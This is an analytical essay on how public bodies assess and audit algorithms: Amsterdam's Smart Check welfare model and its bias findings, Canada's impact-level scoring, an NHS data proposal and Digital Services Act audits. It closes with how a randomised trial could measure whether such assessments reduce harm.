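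The safeguards went far beyond a bias test. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace, and gave it only 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and training to stop staff trusting the model too much. One employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate it and a third would make the decision. The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved the project.

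### The bias the city found and corrected

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city then ran the same check on its own caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing them. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

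Officials had to choose a definition of fairness, and they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They therefore looked at how many people the model wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports calculated other measures as well for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
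| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, the model was harsher on Dutch applicants. The city's own measure is also flawed, because groups with equal scores on it can still face unequal chances of a wrongful flag. Judging by the figures, 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others had nothing to investigate. If the city had brought its measure to exactly 14% for both groups, the chance of a wrongful flag for applicants with nothing to investigate would still have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for the others.

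To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. The gap on the city's measure almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap on the last measure in the table grew, and so did a bias against full-time parents, which the city had not looked for.

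### The people who objected

Amsterdam also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan in the autumn of 2021. The council persuaded them to use fewer variables and drop age, but it still distrusted the idea. In March 2022, before the first bias results, it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It then stopped taking part.

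Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting for nationality would not protect other groups, such as women with a migration background. He also doubted that a government could legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens would do. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt they were "being informed" rather than asked.

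Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thinks the Participation Council was so afraid of another scandal that it would never have supported Smart Check. He may be right, but the council's point about proportionality didn't depend on how well the model worked.

### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the city's register.) The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding the applications that needed a closer look. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, the reverse of its earlier bias. Lighthouse Reports also found that it wrongly flagged parents more often.

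The extra flags can be explained by the training data, in which more than half of the cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. Suppose the true shares were 50% and 7%. The city flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, which is odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by the real odds of 0.07/0.93 gives 0.096, so applicants just above the threshold would have had only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

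Part of the reversal may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would turn up about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. Some of the team wanted another year of testing, but the pilot was affecting real applicants.

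It isn't clear how well the pilot could compare the model with people. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, which made a direct comparison impossible.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the project in late November 2023. The city's register entry now lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally and assesses applications better than staff do. The entry was last changed in September 2025.

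### Two readings of Smart Check

The favourable reading is that the checks worked. Amsterdam tested the model, found that it fell short and dropped it before it could harm many people, whereas the Dutch tax authority had used its model for years. Amsterdam also let journalists examine the failure, which Amazon did not do with its recruiting tool.

The other reading is that the city followed nearly all the advice on responsible AI and still could not rescue a doubtful project. De Zwart thinks the checks encouraged officials to treat fairness as an engineering problem. He would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

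Both readings have some merit, but the wider assessments deserve little credit on either. Smart Check failed a technical check, which measured its errors in live use. The human rights assessment and the outside experts had not stopped it. Only the Participation Council told the city to stop, and the city could ignore it. The case is therefore better evidence for testing a system under real conditions than for adding more forms to fill in beforehand.

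Political accountability probably helped too. Groot Wassink told the city council that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify, and that some parties "would have rightly criticized me". He had to answer to a council that could embarrass him, which made the bad result difficult to ignore.

Stopping did not make the process fair, though, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

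The human rights assessment that Amsterdam used has also been trialled. Researchers at Utrecht University developed it for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021, and government bodies applied it to 15 algorithms in 2023 and 2024, according to the university's Centre for Digital Humanities. The trial report, published by the Government of the Netherlands (2024), recommends that municipalities with the same algorithm share their work. It also recommends clarifying how this assessment relates to others. Both suggestions are sensible, but they are about how to run an assessment and don't address whether it protects anyone.

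### How Canada scores a system

Canada has used impact assessments on a larger scale. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete one before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If a department gets at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level. The table shows some of what the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires at each level.

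| Level | Score | Expert review | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system | None |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system | None |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Head of the department |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

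Suppose a system gets 90 points for risk, or 53%, which puts it at level III. If the department also gets 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The deduction may be fair if the safeguards are good, but the department itself answers the questions about them.

The treatment of missing information is harder to defend, because a department that has studied its system less can face lighter requirements. Under the instructions, officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. Suppose a system's true score is 95 points (56%, level III), but officials can't answer five questions that should have added four points each. They would report 75 points (44%), and the system would again be rated level II.

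Expert reviewers should catch such errors, since they are supposed to check the answers and confirm the level. But the department picks its own reviewers, according to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025). Under the guide, departments should screen reviewers for conflicts of interest and allow perhaps one to three months for the work. A department may publish a summary instead of the full review.

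### What reviewers found in Canada

The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 published assessments by August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect. Nearly half concerned the immigration department, and IT staff had often completed the early ones, according to the group's *AI Governance on the Ground*. These staff may understand a system's code but not know how a late visa affects a family.

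The government's first register of AI systems, published in November 2025, listed 409. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% were for internal use. Many of these probably need no assessment, because they don't help decide anything about members of the public. But a tool that only staff use can still affect applicants, so nobody can work out from these two counts how many assessments are missing. Outsiders couldn't tell how many of New York's bias audits were missing either.

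The rules have improved in response to criticism. The government's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* noted that departments didn't have to publish expert reviews and that the required bias tests didn't cover the model itself. The 2023 directive corrected both problems.

One of the immigration department's assessments left out what matters to applicants, even though the form was complete. It covers a system that sorts temporary visa applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. The system can't refuse anyone, and officers make the final decision without seeing its rules. The department rated the system level II overall and said it had "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms, partly because only people could refuse an application.

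Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared this assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. They found that only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer, and that the department often referred to material the public couldn't see, such as its bias tests. The government's National Research Council had praised the system's approach as "excellent, simple and clear", but its review mostly covered the modelling. On Reddit, applicants were trying to use each other's cases to work out how long they would wait and how much money they had to show. One had a job offer that would expire, and another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth.

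These posts can't show that the sorting system caused any delay or refusal. The applicants didn't know how it had sorted them, people who post on Reddit aren't typical, and only about 5% of the posts were about topics specific to these visas. The system may even shorten the wait for everyone by freeing officers' time. But Das and colleagues are right that the assessment doesn't properly capture the harm of waiting, because a system that only approves applications still affects who gets an answer first. The department could settle the matter by publishing waiting times for each group the system creates, broken down by nationality.

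### The proposal for NHS data

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* notes that the public sector already had established impact assessments, for example to judge how a new policy affects equality. In 2022 the institute, a British research body, proposed an impact assessment for companies and researchers who wanted medical images from England's National Health Service (NHS) to develop AI.

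Applicants would first write an assessment of what could go wrong with their product. They would then discuss it at a workshop with patients and members of the public, and revise it. A committee would read the revised assessment before deciding whether to release the data, and the NHS would publish the assessment. Applicants would have to update it later.

This design avoids the main weakness of Amsterdam's consultation, because a committee that wasn't building the product could refuse data to an applicant who did a poor job. The NHS agreed to pilot it, which the government called a world first. No results seem to have been published since, so it isn't known whether the workshops changed any product or ever led the committee to refuse an applicant.

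### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year what "systemic risks" their services create, for example to fundamental rights or elections. Each must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the Act. According to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*, the auditor must give a clear opinion, and the platform must verify that its own auditor is independent.

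Overall, the auditors found fault with most services. *From regulation to reality*, an article in KPMG's magazine Compact, reports that in the first round, published in late 2024, 18 of 19 services received an adverse or qualified opinion, with Wikipedia the only exception. In the second round, a year later, 19 of the 23 services in scope received negative opinions, and two had not published their reports with the others (Compact, 2026).

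These totals make the platforms look worse than the detailed results do. KPMG (2026) found that 11% of findings were negative in the first year and 6% in the second, apparently counting each obligation separately. A single failure can make the overall opinion negative. If an auditor checks 50 obligations and a platform has an independent 6% chance of failing each one, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. The overall opinion is therefore a poor guide to which platforms are dangerous. The fall from 11% to 6% may mean that platforms improved, or that they chose more lenient auditors or produced better paperwork.

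The auditors did much less with the broadest part of their task. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, reports that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks meaningfully, especially those from recommender systems. In some cases, platforms had set the benchmarks for their own compliance. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the reports on 19 services and found significant problems even in how auditors verified the data that platforms publish about themselves. These results largely confirm the AI Now Institute's warning about such broadly worded audits.

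The first auditor of X, formerly Twitter, was stricter. FTI Consulting criticised the company even on matters that the European Commission was already investigating, and X then replaced it with BDO, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had other reasons to change auditors, but BDO will know that the change followed FTI's criticism.

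The Commission, unlike the auditors, can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that in 2025 the Commission imposed the first major fine under the Act and platforms made binding commitments. The fine, announced in December, was €120 million against X for misleading users about verified accounts, keeping an inadequate archive of adverts and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission had announced preliminary findings on all three in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out, so the audits can't have prompted the case.

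In January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the AI model Grok to its service. In February it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm from addictive features such as endless scrolling. Because these companies have a duty to assess risks, the Commission can act against a poor assessment without first proving how much harm the service did.

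### What the wider methods caught and cost

The most useful objections came from people the systems affected or those who worked with them. Amsterdam's Participation Council questioned the purpose of Smart Check, and Canadian applicants described the harm of waiting. In San José, California, companies were using street images from a city pilot to train software to detect potholes and illegal dumping, as well as tents and vehicles that people lived in. In a test of the software, every correctly detected tent would have counted as a success. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes how its researchers worked with the city's privacy office on a way for community groups to respond to the pilot and influence its scope.

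Forms and expert reviews did less well at finding harm of this kind. Canada's questionnaire includes questions about rights, health and economic interests, but officials who haven't spoken to applicants can answer them all without learning much. Consulting people also has limits. The Participation Council foresaw that the system might discriminate, but it couldn't have known which groups the model would wrongly flag without the bias tests.

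The financial cost was modest in the one case with figures. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but this covers the whole project, so the assessments alone cost less. If the projected savings had been real, the city would have earned the money back in under three months. IJmker and some of her colleagues wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person instead. Consultations can also lose goodwill, because people who give their time and then see the city go ahead anyway may not take part again.

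### A comparison that would measure the effect

None of these trials shows whether wider assessments reduce harm, because none had a comparison group. A government could create one by running technical tests on 40 planned systems and choosing 20 of them at random to also go through a wider assessment with affected people. Researchers would then count wrongful investigations and weeks of delayed payments among the people each system was meant to cover.

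Trials would have to include the projects that departments abandoned. Suppose 20 systems get technical tests, and all of them go live and cause 30 wrongful investigations per 1,000 applicants. Another 20 get wider assessments. Ten of these go live and cause 20 per 1,000, while departments drop the other ten and go back to caseworkers, who cause 36. If each project covers the same number of applicants, the second group's average is 28. Comparing only live systems would suggest that the wider assessment had cut wrongful investigations by a third, when the true reduction was about 7%.

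Canada could learn something without an experiment by comparing systems that scored just below 50% with those just above it, where the stricter rules begin. An unusual number of scores just below 50% would suggest that departments were adjusting their answers. The 22 assessments published by August 2024 were far too few for this comparison, and departments would need better records of what happened to people. In November 2024 the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document complaints, unexpected effects and every case in which staff overrule a system.
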